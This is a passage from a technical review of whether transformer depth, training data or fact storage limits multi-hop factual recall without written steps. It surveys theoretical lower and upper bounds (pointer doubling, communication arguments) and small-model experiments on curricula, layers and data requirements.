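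Resolving hops out of order does not always save layers. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer trained to find paths through a tree. The model works backwards from the goal, moving up one level per layer. It follows parts of the path in parallel, but long paths can still require more layers than it has.

Recalling everything at once also gets harder with each hop, because the number of possible answers grows quickly. If every entity has 17 relations, each leading to a different entity, there are 17 candidates after one hop, 289 after two and 83,521 after four. A model can't usefully hold all of these in one hidden state, so it would have to favour the ones most strongly associated with the question. Accuracy would then depend on how closely the start and end of a chain are linked in training text, and would decline gradually as the links weakened. Extra layers would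 help only if they improved recall or selection among the candidates.

Parallel recall is therefore most plausible for chains such as the one from "Imagine" to Japan, whose entities often appear together. It poorly explains Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers to Greenblatt's three-hop questions, which combine facts that few texts connect. For these chains, a model probably needs each intermediate result before it can look up the next fact, so the number of layers could still limit how many hops it can complete.

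## What theory proves about depth and sequential composition

Experiments show how trained models use their layers, while theory addresses whether any model with the same number of layers could do better. A lower bound proves that a task needs at least a certain number of layers, whatever the weights. An upper bound shows that a certain number is enough with some choice of weights, though training may never find those weights.

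The lower bounds below do not come close to ruling out three-hop questions at the depth of real models, so they do not show that depth alone explains failures at three hops. Some of the upper bounds need far fewer layers than one per hop. However, most of these results concern facts written in the prompt, which a transformer can combine in ways that are much harder with facts stored in its weights.

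The smallest version of GPT-2 is a convenient example of what each bound means in practice. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and a hidden state of 768 numbers, or 64 per head. The calculations below assume 16 bits per number.

### One layer and two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions if the functions have enough entries. In their task, the prompt lists n facts of one kind, such as "the mother of John is Helen", and n facts of another, such as "Helen is a doctor". It then asks for the profession of John's mother, and the model must produce the answer at the token "John". Take a layer with H heads, each of which outputs d numbers at a precision of p bits. It must get some of these questions wrong if

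n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

The proof uses an example with three people. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier is given the name John and must find the profession of John's mother. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen", the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know that Xavier will need Helen's profession, so her message must cover everyone on her list. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message. Xavier will then give the wrong answer for one of those lists whenever they differ on the profession of John's mother.

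An attention head is in Xavier's position. It outputs a weighted average, to which Faye's part of the prompt contributes d numbers and a total weight, each stored in p bits. All H heads together therefore receive H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part. The weights can depend on "John" but not on "Helen", because the layer is still retrieving "Helen" in the same step.

For GPT-2 small, the right-hand side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of about 1,220 facts or more. With 5,000 facts of each kind, one such layer must get at least 27 per cent of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. This lower bound never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

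Those are realistic sizes, but no language model has only one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for several layers. By the second layer, the token "John" can already carry "Helen", so attention can go straight to her profession. They also point out that the proof makes very little use of the first function. The limit arises because attention must select what to read before the token has the information about what to look for. One layer would have the same trouble finding Einstein's birthplace in a long list if the answer had to appear at the last token of "where was Einstein born?", because that token has not yet received the name.

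Peng and colleagues also prove that, even with written reasoning, a single layer needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of n/(Hdp) to apply a function repeatedly. With the constant from their proof, this number exceeds one for GPT-2 small only if the function has more than about 120 million entries.

### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for models with more than one layer that does not rest on an unproven conjecture. The bound applies to decoders, the type of transformer behind current language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They proved that a decoder with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its width grows with the length of the prompt.

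Their task is harder than an ordinary chain because each function after the first takes two inputs, the result of the previous step and an extra argument that appears only at the end of the prompt. The version with two functions is like asking what Ann pays for bread at her local shop. The prompt first gives the price of every product at every shop, then everyone's local shop, then "Ann" and finally "bread".

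This order makes the task hard. The tokens that list people's shops can attend to the prices, and if the product were known, they could be used to compute what each person pays. But they come before "bread", so they have no information about which price matters. The price tokens have access to even less, since everything else comes after them. Three layers are enough. In the first, the "Ann" token retrieves Ann's shop. In the second, the "bread" token retrieves the shop from the "Ann" token, and in the third, it retrieves the price. In general, a very narrow model with L + 1 layers can do the task.

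To show that L layers can't, Chen and colleagues track, layer by layer, what information about the earlier tables can reach the later tokens. Each token receives only a limited number of bits from the tokens before it, so after each layer, many versions of the earlier tables would still have produced exactly the same messages. After L layers, there are still two price lists that have different answers but give the last token the same information.

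The theorem says that the model fails when

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt and d is again the size of one head's output. The number of layers must be fixed or grow extremely slowly with n. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a prompt of a million tokens the right-hand side is about 1.06. GPT-2 small has an Hdp of 768 × 16 = 12,288. The theorem therefore does not exclude even a two-layer version of it.

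The size of prompt that would exclude this model follows from the task in the proof, which Chen and colleagues build from a constant K:

K = (HdpL)⁸ × 8^(2L²)

For two layers at GPT-2 small's width, K is 24,576⁸ × 8⁸, or about 2 × 10⁴². The longest table in the prompt has K¹⁴ entries, which is more than 10⁵⁹⁰ tokens. The result is mathematically important as the first proof of such a limit for two layers, but it does not apply to any prompt that someone could write.

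### A lower bound for recall from weights

The theorem in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* covers the right task: the prompt contains k relation names followed by an entity, and the facts are in the weights. It considers a decoder with L layers and H heads, and here d is the size of the whole hidden state. The theorem assumes that the amount of attention the model pays to each token does not depend on which entity the question names. The model may treat "spouse" and "employer" differently, but it must distribute its attention in the same way for "Imagine" as for any other song. If k is also at least two less than the number of entities, then there is some set of relations for which

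L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof uses another communication game. Alice holds the k relation names, Bob holds the entity, and both know the model's weights and the stored facts.

1. The relation names come before the entity, so their hidden states cannot depend on it. Alice can compute all of them, at every layer, without hearing from Bob.
2. Bob must compute the hidden states of the last four tokens, which are the entity, a question mark, "Answer" and a colon. He needs to know what each head reads from Alice's tokens. Since the attention weights don't depend on the entity, Alice can calculate these sums in advance. She sends one vector for each of the four tokens, in each head and each layer, at pd bits per vector. Her message has 4LpdH bits.
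3. Bob can now work out the answer for his entity. Alice would have sent the same message for any other entity, so the message must determine the answers for all of them. The number of different chains of relations, counting two as the same if they give the same answer for every entity, can't exceed the number of possible messages, 2^(4LpdH).
4. It remains to find relations that produce many different chains. The proof uses two relations, f and g, and places all the entities but one in a circle. The relation f moves every entity in the circle one place round. The relation g drops whichever entity has reached a marked place into a sink, from which it never returns. If no two g's come in a row, each g drops a different entity, so the contents of the sink reveal where the g's were. There are at least 1.5ᵏ such chains, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits. Hence 4LpdH > k/2, which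 gives the bound.

The five three-hop chains are fff, ffg, fgf, gff and gfg. Alice needs to send 2.3 bits to tell Bob which one it is, and GPT-2 small's 12 layers let her send about 7 million bits.

With p = 16, d = 768 and H = 12, the bound becomes L ≥ k/1,179,648. For three hops, this is 0.0000025 of a layer. The bound requires a second layer only when the chain has more than 1,179,648 hops, and all 12 layers only at about 13 million hops. The proof also allows each head to send 768 numbers, although a head in GPT-2 small sends only 64. Correcting for this changes the bound to L ≥ k/98,304, which is still far below one layer for short chains.

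No argument based on how much Alice has to tell Bob can show that three hops need many layers. If the model knows 20 relations, she can send him the names of the three in the question in only 13 bits.

The assumption that attention doesn't depend on the entity is a separate weakness. The paper argues that there is no obvious way for entity-dependent attention to make the task easier, but leaves open whether the bound would hold without the assumption. Chen and colleagues' bound needs no such assumption, but it doesn't apply here because an ordinary multi-hop question has no extra arguments that arrive at the end.

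### What the lower bounds can explain

All three proofs count only what passes between tokens, and assume that the model can compute any function within a token in a single layer. This makes the theorems stronger, because a limit on such a powerful model also applies to a real one. But it means the theorems don't cover how many layers each stored hop takes, which is what matters for the layer-budget explanation.

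If a layer could compute anything, the model could produce "Yoko Ono" in one step as soon as "performer", "spouse" and "Imagine" had reached the same token. It would need a table with an entry for every combination of an entity and a sequence of relations. For 500 entities and 20 relations, a table of three-hop answers has 500 × 20³ = 4 million entries. A model that has to cover everything in its training text can't store such tables, so it must build answers from single facts. The theorems don't establish how many layers that takes.

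They do support the weaker claim that at any fixed width some chains are too long. Results based on widely accepted conjectures support a similar conclusion. Transformers with a fixed number of layers are provably no more powerful than a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, if TC⁰ is weaker than a class called NC¹, as most theorists believe, the number of layers must grow with the number of hops even in a world of five entities. The conjecture doesn't determine how fast the number of layers must grow.

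Peng and colleagues use a related conjecture to argue that no fixed number of layers can solve certain logic and derivation problems of every size. They add that the difficulty begins only when the number of steps exceeds the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about ten for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. They describe such results as "mere warnings". The bounds can explain why a fixed network can't follow chains of unlimited length, but a failure at three hops is far below the limits they establish.

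### Eight hops in three rounds

If all the facts are in the prompt, a method called pointer doubling can follow a chain of eight hops in three steps, rather than the eight sequential steps it seems to need. In a chain that leads from A to B, from B to C and so on to I, each fact has its own token, which starts by pointing one hop ahead. In every round, each token copies the pointer of the token for the entity it points to.

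| Token for | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | **I** |
| B | C | D | F | – |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| D | E | F | H | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |
| F | G | H | – | – |
| G | H | I | – | – |
| H | I | – | – | – |

A dash means that the chain has run out. In round 3, A points to E and must be updated to point to wherever E leads after four more hops. The token for E already stores that result, because the earlier rounds computed it at the same time as the first half of the chain. Each round doubles the distance, so 16 hops need four rounds and a thousand need ten.

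Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a decoder can work like this. In their task, one hop goes from a letter in a string to the letter that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b", because "b" followed the previous "a". That "b" leads in turn to "c". For k hops, a transformer needs only

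⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It needs one attention head per layer, and the size of its hidden state doesn't have to grow with k. The proof does assume that the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the string. Eight hops take five layers, two to find the first pointers and three to double them. Following the chain at one hop per layer after the first would take nine.

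Sanford and colleagues also give a lower bound, which depends on a conjecture about how quickly a network of computers with limited memory can tell one large ring from two rings half its size. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k for very long chains and fairly narrow models, so no method can do much better than doubling.

Transformers can learn this solution through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers of two to six layers on up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for 16, in line with the formula. The attention patterns inside the trained models matched the pointers in the proof.

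By this formula, ten hops need five layers. A large model should therefore be able to complete ten-hop lookups from tables in the prompt, as GPT-6 Astra did, whether or not it uses doubling. Its success on those lookups is weak evidence about how many stored facts it can chain.

Doubling requires each token to attend to the next fact in order to combine it with its own, so in a decoder the next fact must come earlier in the prompt. Sanford and colleagues' task meets this condition because every hop leads backwards. In Chen and colleagues' task, an argument appears only at the end, so doubling fails in a decoder. An encoder, where every token can attend to the whole prompt, needs only about log L layers for that task.

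In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extended doubling to graphs, where an entity can lead to several others and the task is to decide whether a path connects two given entities. Their construction runs 17 layers, repeats a two-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times for a graph of n entities, and ends with one more layer. With 32 layers it can handle up to 128 entities, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion.

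Those figures overstate what a language model of that depth could do. The construction needs n³ blank tokens after the graph as working space, which is more than 2 million for 128 entities. This extra space lets the number of layers grow very slowly. The construction also needs some heads that attend to later tokens, which decoders don't have.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Doubling works because every fact in the prompt has its own token, and all the tokens pass through the layers at the same time. A question about "the currency of the country of birth of the spouse of the performer of Imagine" names only one entity, the song. No token represents Yoko Ono at the start, so the model cannot look up her country of birth while it is still identifying John Lennon.

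There are three ways to bring doubling back, all of them expensive.

**A token for every entity.** *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. In the paper's example, the prompt contains the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model must supply the fact that quarterbacks play football. The formal task has k steps of each kind, and each step rearranges the same N items. When k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough.

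Doubling works in this construction even though half the facts are stored, because the prompt has a token for every item at every step. In the first layer, each token uses the attention weights to look up its own stored fact. This spreads the stored facts across the prompt, so the remaining layers can double them. For eight steps of each kind and 1,000 items, the model needs only four layers, but the prompt has 8,000 tokens and the hidden state has kN(3 + log₂ k) = 48,000 numbers, more than 60 times as many as in GPT-2 small. A narrower model can do this if the same few stored rearrangements recur along the chain.

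Filler tokens like the 300 Greenblatt added to his questions could in principle provide the missing places. But if each one held a single candidate, they would cover only a tiny part of the knowledge stored in a large model, and his results don't show that models use them this way.

A model could also combine the relations first, working out what "the country of birth of the spouse of" does before it knows whose spouse the question is about. It would merge neighbouring relations into pairs, then merge those pairs, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this kind of task needs few layers when the number of entities is fixed. Their theorem concerns regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Following relations fits this description if each entity is a state and each relation is a symbol. For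 n symbols, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers can cover 64 hops.

They also trained ordinary transformers on a task of this type. Each token was one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, and after every token the model had to give the combined effect of all the permutations so far. The rules for combining them were in the weights, not the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line to the depth that models needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on n tokens:

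depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the chain's length required about five more layers. If this trend holds, a 24-layer model could follow about 310 steps. Width helped much less, as doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven steps.

A trained transformer can therefore follow hundreds of steps through stored knowledge, which is strong evidence against any general rule that each hop needs several layers. But the task was unusually favourable, because the models trained on 100 million sequences and were given the correct answer at every intermediate step. The stored knowledge was also tiny. It involved only 60 permutations, so six bits are enough to identify the combined effect of any stretch of the sequence.

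A relation between people takes many more bits to store. Specifying one completely for 1,000 people, where the answer for each could be any person, takes 1,000 × log₂ 1,000, or about 10,000 bits. GPT-2 small's hidden state has 12,288 bits, so even if it used every bit, it couldn't hold an arbitrary relation over more than about 1,200 people. The size of a relation also explains why doubling doesn't contradict the linear bound in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. That bound limits the product of depth and width, and doubling saves depth by using more width.

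**Storing compound facts.** The third option is to store compound facts in the weights, as a person might memorize the name of a friend's grandmother. The table shows how much storage this takes for 1,000 people with 17 relations each, as in Johnston, Sanz and Belrose's experiments.

| Relations per stored fact | Facts to store | Lookups for eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 289,000 | 4 |
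| 4 | 84 million | 2 |
| 8 | 7 trillion | 1 |

At ten bits per fact and two bits per parameter, the third row would take about 400 million parameters for 1,000 people, and the last row about 35 trillion. A model has room for compound facts only for combinations that come up often, which makes these facts hard to tell apart from shortcuts.

For rare combinations of stored facts, the practical method is therefore probably to recall one hop at a time, though none of these theorems proves that it is the only method. Working one hop at a time would not limit a model to three hops, because the construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* needs only one layer per stored hop if the model is wide enough. If real models need ten layers for each hop, the reason is how training arranges their facts and computations.

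### Whether training can find these solutions

Upper bounds only show that suitable weights exist. Wang, Nichani and colleagues also found that the number of examples a model needs to learn their task depends heavily on whether training includes shorter chains. Their proof covers learners that access the data only through averages of limited accuracy, a common way to model gradient descent, the usual training method. If such a learner trains only on the full task with k steps of each kind, either the number of examples or the computation it needs must grow exponentially with k.

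Adding shorter chains to the training data removes this barrier. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially in N and k if the data also includes chains of one, two, four and so on up to k steps. This holds whether the shorter chains come first or all the lengths are mixed together. The model can learn to double a short chain and then reuse what it learned on a longer one.

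This result favours the training explanation, because the same network, with enough layers for the whole chain, can fail or succeed depending on the examples. It applies to a simplified transformer with attention but no feed-forward sublayers, on a task in which half the facts are in the prompt. Experiments on a related problem provide some support. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work by Saparov and others in which transformers had more difficulty learning to search larger graphs.

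The theorem doesn't determine how many examples a three-hop question needs, because the exponent in the lower bound contains an unspecified constant. Finding that number for three and four hops requires training models and counting the examples they need.

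## Layers and training data needed per hop in small trained models

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a May 2025 paper from a group based mainly at Saarland University, measures the layers and training data needed for each hop. The researchers trained a small network on questions with two, three or four hops, adding questions until it could answer new ones. They also varied the number of layers, which helps to show whether a failure comes from too few layers or too little training data.

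### Data needed for each added hop

The larger dataset has 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "boss". The people are divided into five tiers of 100, and each relation links a person to someone in the next tier. Every question starts with someone in the bottom tier, such as Jennifer in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

The network had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small and started with random weights. Its training data always included every fact, plus a random sample of questions of one length with their answers. The researchers tested it on new questions of the same length, which it had to answer immediately. A random guess among the 100 people in the right tier would be correct 1 per cent of the time.

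The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. A dash means that too few different questions exist for a test of that size.

| Questions in training | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | – | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

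The network learned two hops from 20,000 questions, three from 200,000 and four from 2 million. With half as many questions, it scored below 7 per cent at both three and four hops. On a smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations, 4,000 questions were enough for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

Each extra hop multiplied the data requirement by about ten with 20 relations and by four or five with 10 relations. The researchers conclude that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, but three chain lengths are too few to establish that, and the sizes they tested are far apart.

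The network had to be trained on half of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions, a quarter of the 800,000 three-hop questions and an eighth of the 16 million four-hop questions, so the required share fell with each added hop. At four hops, it could answer questions from the 14 million left out of training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

The figures also depend on training time. The researchers trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops on the larger dataset. Some of the networks that failed might have succeeded after much longer training, as in grokking, so the table doesn't show the minimum data a network would need with unlimited training time.

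### Why longer chains need more examples

Each additional hop both requires the network to chain one more fact and multiplies the number of possible relation sequences by 20, from 400 at two hops to 8,000 at three and 160,000 at four.

To test whether the need for more training data comes from the number of relation combinations or the number of facts in the chain, the researchers limited the relations that could appear in the first two hops of four-hop questions. When they allowed only one relation in each of those positions, 400 relation sequences remained, as in the two-hop task, and 20,000 training questions were enough. The number of questions needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the number of relation combinations is the main cause.

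The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. If every question begins with the same two relations, the network can learn them as a single compound relation by storing only 100 answers, one for each person in the bottom tier. The restriction may therefore have shortened the chain as well as reducing the number of combinations.

Seeing individual facts too rarely in training is unlikely to be why the network failed at three and four hops. Each position in a chain can hold any of 2,000 facts, because 100 people have 20 relations each. With 20,000 training questions, each fact appears in a given position about ten times on average, whether the questions have two hops or four. Nearly every fact therefore appeared as a later hop during training, which Ye and colleagues found necessary.

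A more likely obstacle is that learning only part of a chain doesn't improve the network's answers. The links between people are random, so finding the first two people but not the third doesn't help it guess the answer. Training therefore does little to strengthen the first two steps. Wang, Nichani and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their task, where the intermediate results are uncorrelated with the answer.

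The timing of learning in the Saarland experiments fits this account. The researchers repeated activation patching at checkpoints throughout a successful four-hop training run and found that the network's first three lookups emerged together, at around step 17,000.

### Starting with shorter chains

Shorter questions should help because they make the early steps useful on their own. The researchers tested this by adding 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions to the four-hop training data. They either mixed all the questions from the start or used a curriculum, training first on two-hop questions, then adding the three-hop questions, and finally the four-hop ones. They left out test questions that contained a shorter training question.

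| Four-hop questions in training | Four-hop only | Mixed with shorter questions | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| 40,000 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 36.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The row for 100,000 questions is the best evidence for the training explanation in these experiments. The mixed version scored 3.7 per cent and the curriculum version 100 per cent, though both had 12 layers, the same facts and questions, and 40,000 training steps. They differed only in the order of the questions and in the learning-rate schedule, which the curriculum restarted at each stage. A shortage of layers therefore can't explain why the mixed version failed.

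The curriculum used 232,000 questions in total, including the shorter ones, compared with 2 million for training on four-hop questions alone. Longer chains still needed more data, with 40,000 questions of the target length for three hops and 100,000 for four. Activation patching showed that the network learned the first lookup in the first stage, then added the second and third in later stages.

The poor results from mixing are harder to explain, because mixing was enough in Wang, Nichani and colleagues' proof and in their test of a more standard transformer. That model learned four-step chains from 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps, but failed when every example had four steps. In the Saarland experiments, mixing halved the training data needed for four hops on the smaller dataset but made no difference on the larger one.

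Wang, Nichani and colleagues put half the facts in the prompt and told the model how many steps to take. These differences between the tasks could affect the results, but neither group tested them separately.

### About one layer per hop

The Saarland researchers trained linear probes on a successful network's hidden states to see how it answers four-hop questions. Only the last token of the prompt carried information about all three bridge entities and the answer.

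They then used activation patching to test whether the network relied on that information. For each question, they chose another whose chain differed in only one person, and copied the last token's hidden state from that question's run into the original run. Changing the first person had the largest effect at layer 1 and little effect at higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered at progressively higher layers.

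This network therefore resolves hops in the order of the chain, as premise 1 of the layer-budget argument requires. It also seems to read each relation only at the hop that uses it, since changing the hidden state of the fourth relation's token at layer 4 still affected the answer.

The lookups take about one layer each, far fewer than the 5 to 13 layers that studies of Llama 3 8B suggest for a second hop. This may be because each position in these chains requires only 2,000 facts, which one layer can easily store, whereas a large language model stores far more facts across many layers.

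### Removing layers

The most direct evidence that longer chains need more layers comes from a preliminary experiment with shallower networks. The researchers used the smaller dataset and gave each network the amount of data that had been enough for a 12-layer network.

| Layers in network | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
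| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A network needed three layers to score above 90 per cent for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. A lack of storage can't explain this, because the dataset's single facts take up less than 15,000 bits, while even the two-layer network has about 14 million parameters in its layers. Depth therefore limits these networks, as the layer-budget explanation predicts.

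The exact layer counts are less certain. Elsewhere, the researchers count 80 per cent accuracy as success, and by that standard four hops need only four layers. The two-layer network also did better on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones, possibly because it was trained on four times as many four-hop questions. More data might have helped the shallow networks in other cases too.

Width can matter as well. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer scored 12 per cent on three-step problems with a hidden state of 128 numbers and 99.6 per cent with one of 512. The Saarland networks all used 768, and the researchers did not test whether a wider network could do the same task with fewer layers.

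The need for more layers agrees with the Saarland paper's theorem, but the theorem's bound is far too loose to predict the numbers in the table.

### Adding layers and pretraining

Adding layers to the 12-layer network raised scores much less than adding training questions did. The researchers also trained the medium and large versions of GPT-2, which have 24 and 36 layers and are also wider, on the smaller dataset. With 40,000 four-hop questions, the 12-, 24- and 36-layer models scored 9, 10 and 11 per cent. With 80,000, they scored 96, 100 and 100 per cent.

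The 12-layer network failed with 40,000 training questions, and tripling its layers did not help, but doubling the data solved the problem at every size. This suggests that the network lacked data rather than layers. So a failure at three or four hops does not by itself show a depth limit, even in a task where depth does limit very shallow networks.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar result over a wider range of sizes. Their data requirement grew at the same rate for GPT-2 models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports that smaller models, given enough training, matched larger ones at predicting missing facts in a network of linked entities.

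The Saarland researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which OpenAI pretrained on web text. It needed about as much data as the network with random starting weights on the larger dataset, and more on the smaller one. On the larger dataset, it scored 88 per cent after training on 200,000 three-hop questions and 100 per cent after 2 million four-hop ones. The researchers suspect that its older method of encoding token positions and their lack of tuning hurt its performance, so this is only weak evidence about pretraining. They ran each of these extra experiments once.

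### Learning that two descriptions mean the same person

Chang and colleagues describe more precisely what the extra examples teach. If a model sees that "the performer of Imagine" and "the performer of Jealous Guy" always have the same answers when followed by the same relations, it can learn to treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. It can then apply what it has learned about one to new questions about the other.

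In a test using random facts, the model was trained only on complete chains. The more training chains shared an ending with a new question, the sooner the model learned to answer it, though one such chain was usually not enough.

In their two-hop task, the input has three tokens, each with n possible values. They proved that a learner of this kind needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

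nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/m

and m is the number of shared endings it needs before it treats two descriptions as equivalent. If m is 2, c is 2.25. In their experiments, the exponent was 2.26 for two hops and 2.58 for three.

Based on these exponents alone, adding a third hop with 50 possible tokens would multiply the requirement by about 3.5. That increase is much smaller than in the Saarland experiments, though the tasks and tests differ, and the exponents leave out any constant factor. How much an extra hop raises the requirement depends on the task.

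Writing out the intermediate steps almost removes the penalty for extra hops. When Chang and colleagues trained models to produce the bridge entities as text, the exponents for two, three and five hops became nearly equal, and the three-hop exponent fell to 1.76. The model can then learn from the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

Hidden states show the same learning process. Chang and colleagues found that different descriptions of the same bridge entity produced increasingly similar states as the evidence that they were equivalent grew. Zhang and colleagues replaced a bridge entity's hidden state with one produced for the same entity by a different fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong, but it stopped doing so at about the time the model began to answer new questions.

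A model can learn to connect two facts without seeing either fact by itself. When Ye and colleagues trained a model only on two-hop questions, it still learned to answer new combinations, though more slowly.

Some questions remain difficult even with plentiful training data. "Which role did the director of Citizen Kane play in Citizen Kane?" uses the film twice, once to find Orson Welles and again to find his role. In Chang and colleagues' version of this problem, models formed separate representations of the same bridge entity (Welles in this example) for different starting points. Neither using a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor having models write out intermediate steps fully solved the problem.

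### Invented biographies in ordinary language

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, moved these tests closer to ordinary text. They trained GPT-2 small on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and then asked it questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. When the biographies contained only single facts, the model answered nearly all single-hop questions but almost no two-hop ones. Adding two-hop questions during fine-tuning raised its two-hop accuracy to only 8 per cent.

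The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine combinations of formats. The best combination raised accuracy to 76 per cent for people who appeared in those statements but not in the fine-tuning questions. Statements that always named the bridge entity did not help on their own. For people who appeared in no two-hop statements, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every version.

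Three-hop accuracy also stayed at 1 or 2 per cent, even for people in the two-hop statements. GPT-2 small's pretraining text here contained no three-hop statements, and the model has 12 layers, the same number as the Saarland network that learned four hops. The low three-hop accuracy therefore need not reflect a depth limit, although it would look like a sudden one on a graph.

The 76 per cent may not reflect true chaining either. Karmim and colleagues think the extra text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Venuto and Venuto also found limited transfer between facts. When they put only some of the never-composed facts into their second-hop format, accuracy on new combinations improved only partly in a small dataset and not at all in a larger one.

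### How far the results apply to large language models

The Saarland dataset is easier than real knowledge because its people belong to fixed tiers, so each fact always appears at the same position in a chain. The network can store each fact in one suitable layer, without needing copies at several depths. The experiments therefore avoid much of the problem behind the fact-location explanation, and show only that 12 layers are enough for four hops when every fact has a fixed position in the chain.

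The data requirement probably doesn't carry over directly to large models. No text corpus could contain an eighth of all possible four-hop combinations of real facts, or even a quarter of the three-hop ones. Yet Gemini 3 Pro answered about a third of Greenblatt's unusual three-hop questions, so large models must be able to reuse some of what they learn from other chains. Chang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. In natural language, the same relation can appear at any hop, whereas their tasks used a different random function for each step.

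Ordinary pretraining may still provide little practice in chaining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt links one person to another and asks for the linked person's birth year, which is also in the prompt. Of the models tested, only transformers with 8 billion parameters made much progress after training on a trillion tokens, reaching about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. The models did not have to recall stored facts, so the result concerns chaining itself.

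Targeted training can also help pretrained models. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that models learned to reason without written steps from synthetic data, and that this skill transferred to problems in natural language. This supports the training explanation beyond small networks, although, as the title indicates, the gains had a limit.

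## Whether larger and deeper models recall longer chains

Tripling the depth of the Saarland researchers' 12-layer network barely raised its accuracy, but that network only had to store a few thousand invented facts. Large pretrained models have to fit much more knowledge into their layers, so extra depth might help them more. Comparing a small model with a large one doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the larger model usually has a wider hidden state and more parameters as well as more layers, and each could help for a different reason.

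### Parameters, width and layers

In a transformer of the usual design, a layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the number of values in the hidden state. The attention sublayer has 4d² of them and the feed-forward sublayer has 8d². A model with L layers therefore has about

12Ld²

parameters, plus those that convert tokens into vectors and back. Doubling the layers doubles this number, while doubling the width quadruples it. Developers usually increase both. Llama 3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but only two and a half times as many layers, because its hidden state is also twice as wide.

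If the layer-budget explanation is right, adding layers should help directly. Adding parameters could help by giving a model room to store second copies of its facts, or by letting it learn to chain facts from fewer examples. Larger models also recall more single facts, so a fair comparison should use composition rates rather than raw accuracy.

### Three sizes of Llama 2

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts. They looked for signs of each hop in the hidden states rather than measuring accuracy.

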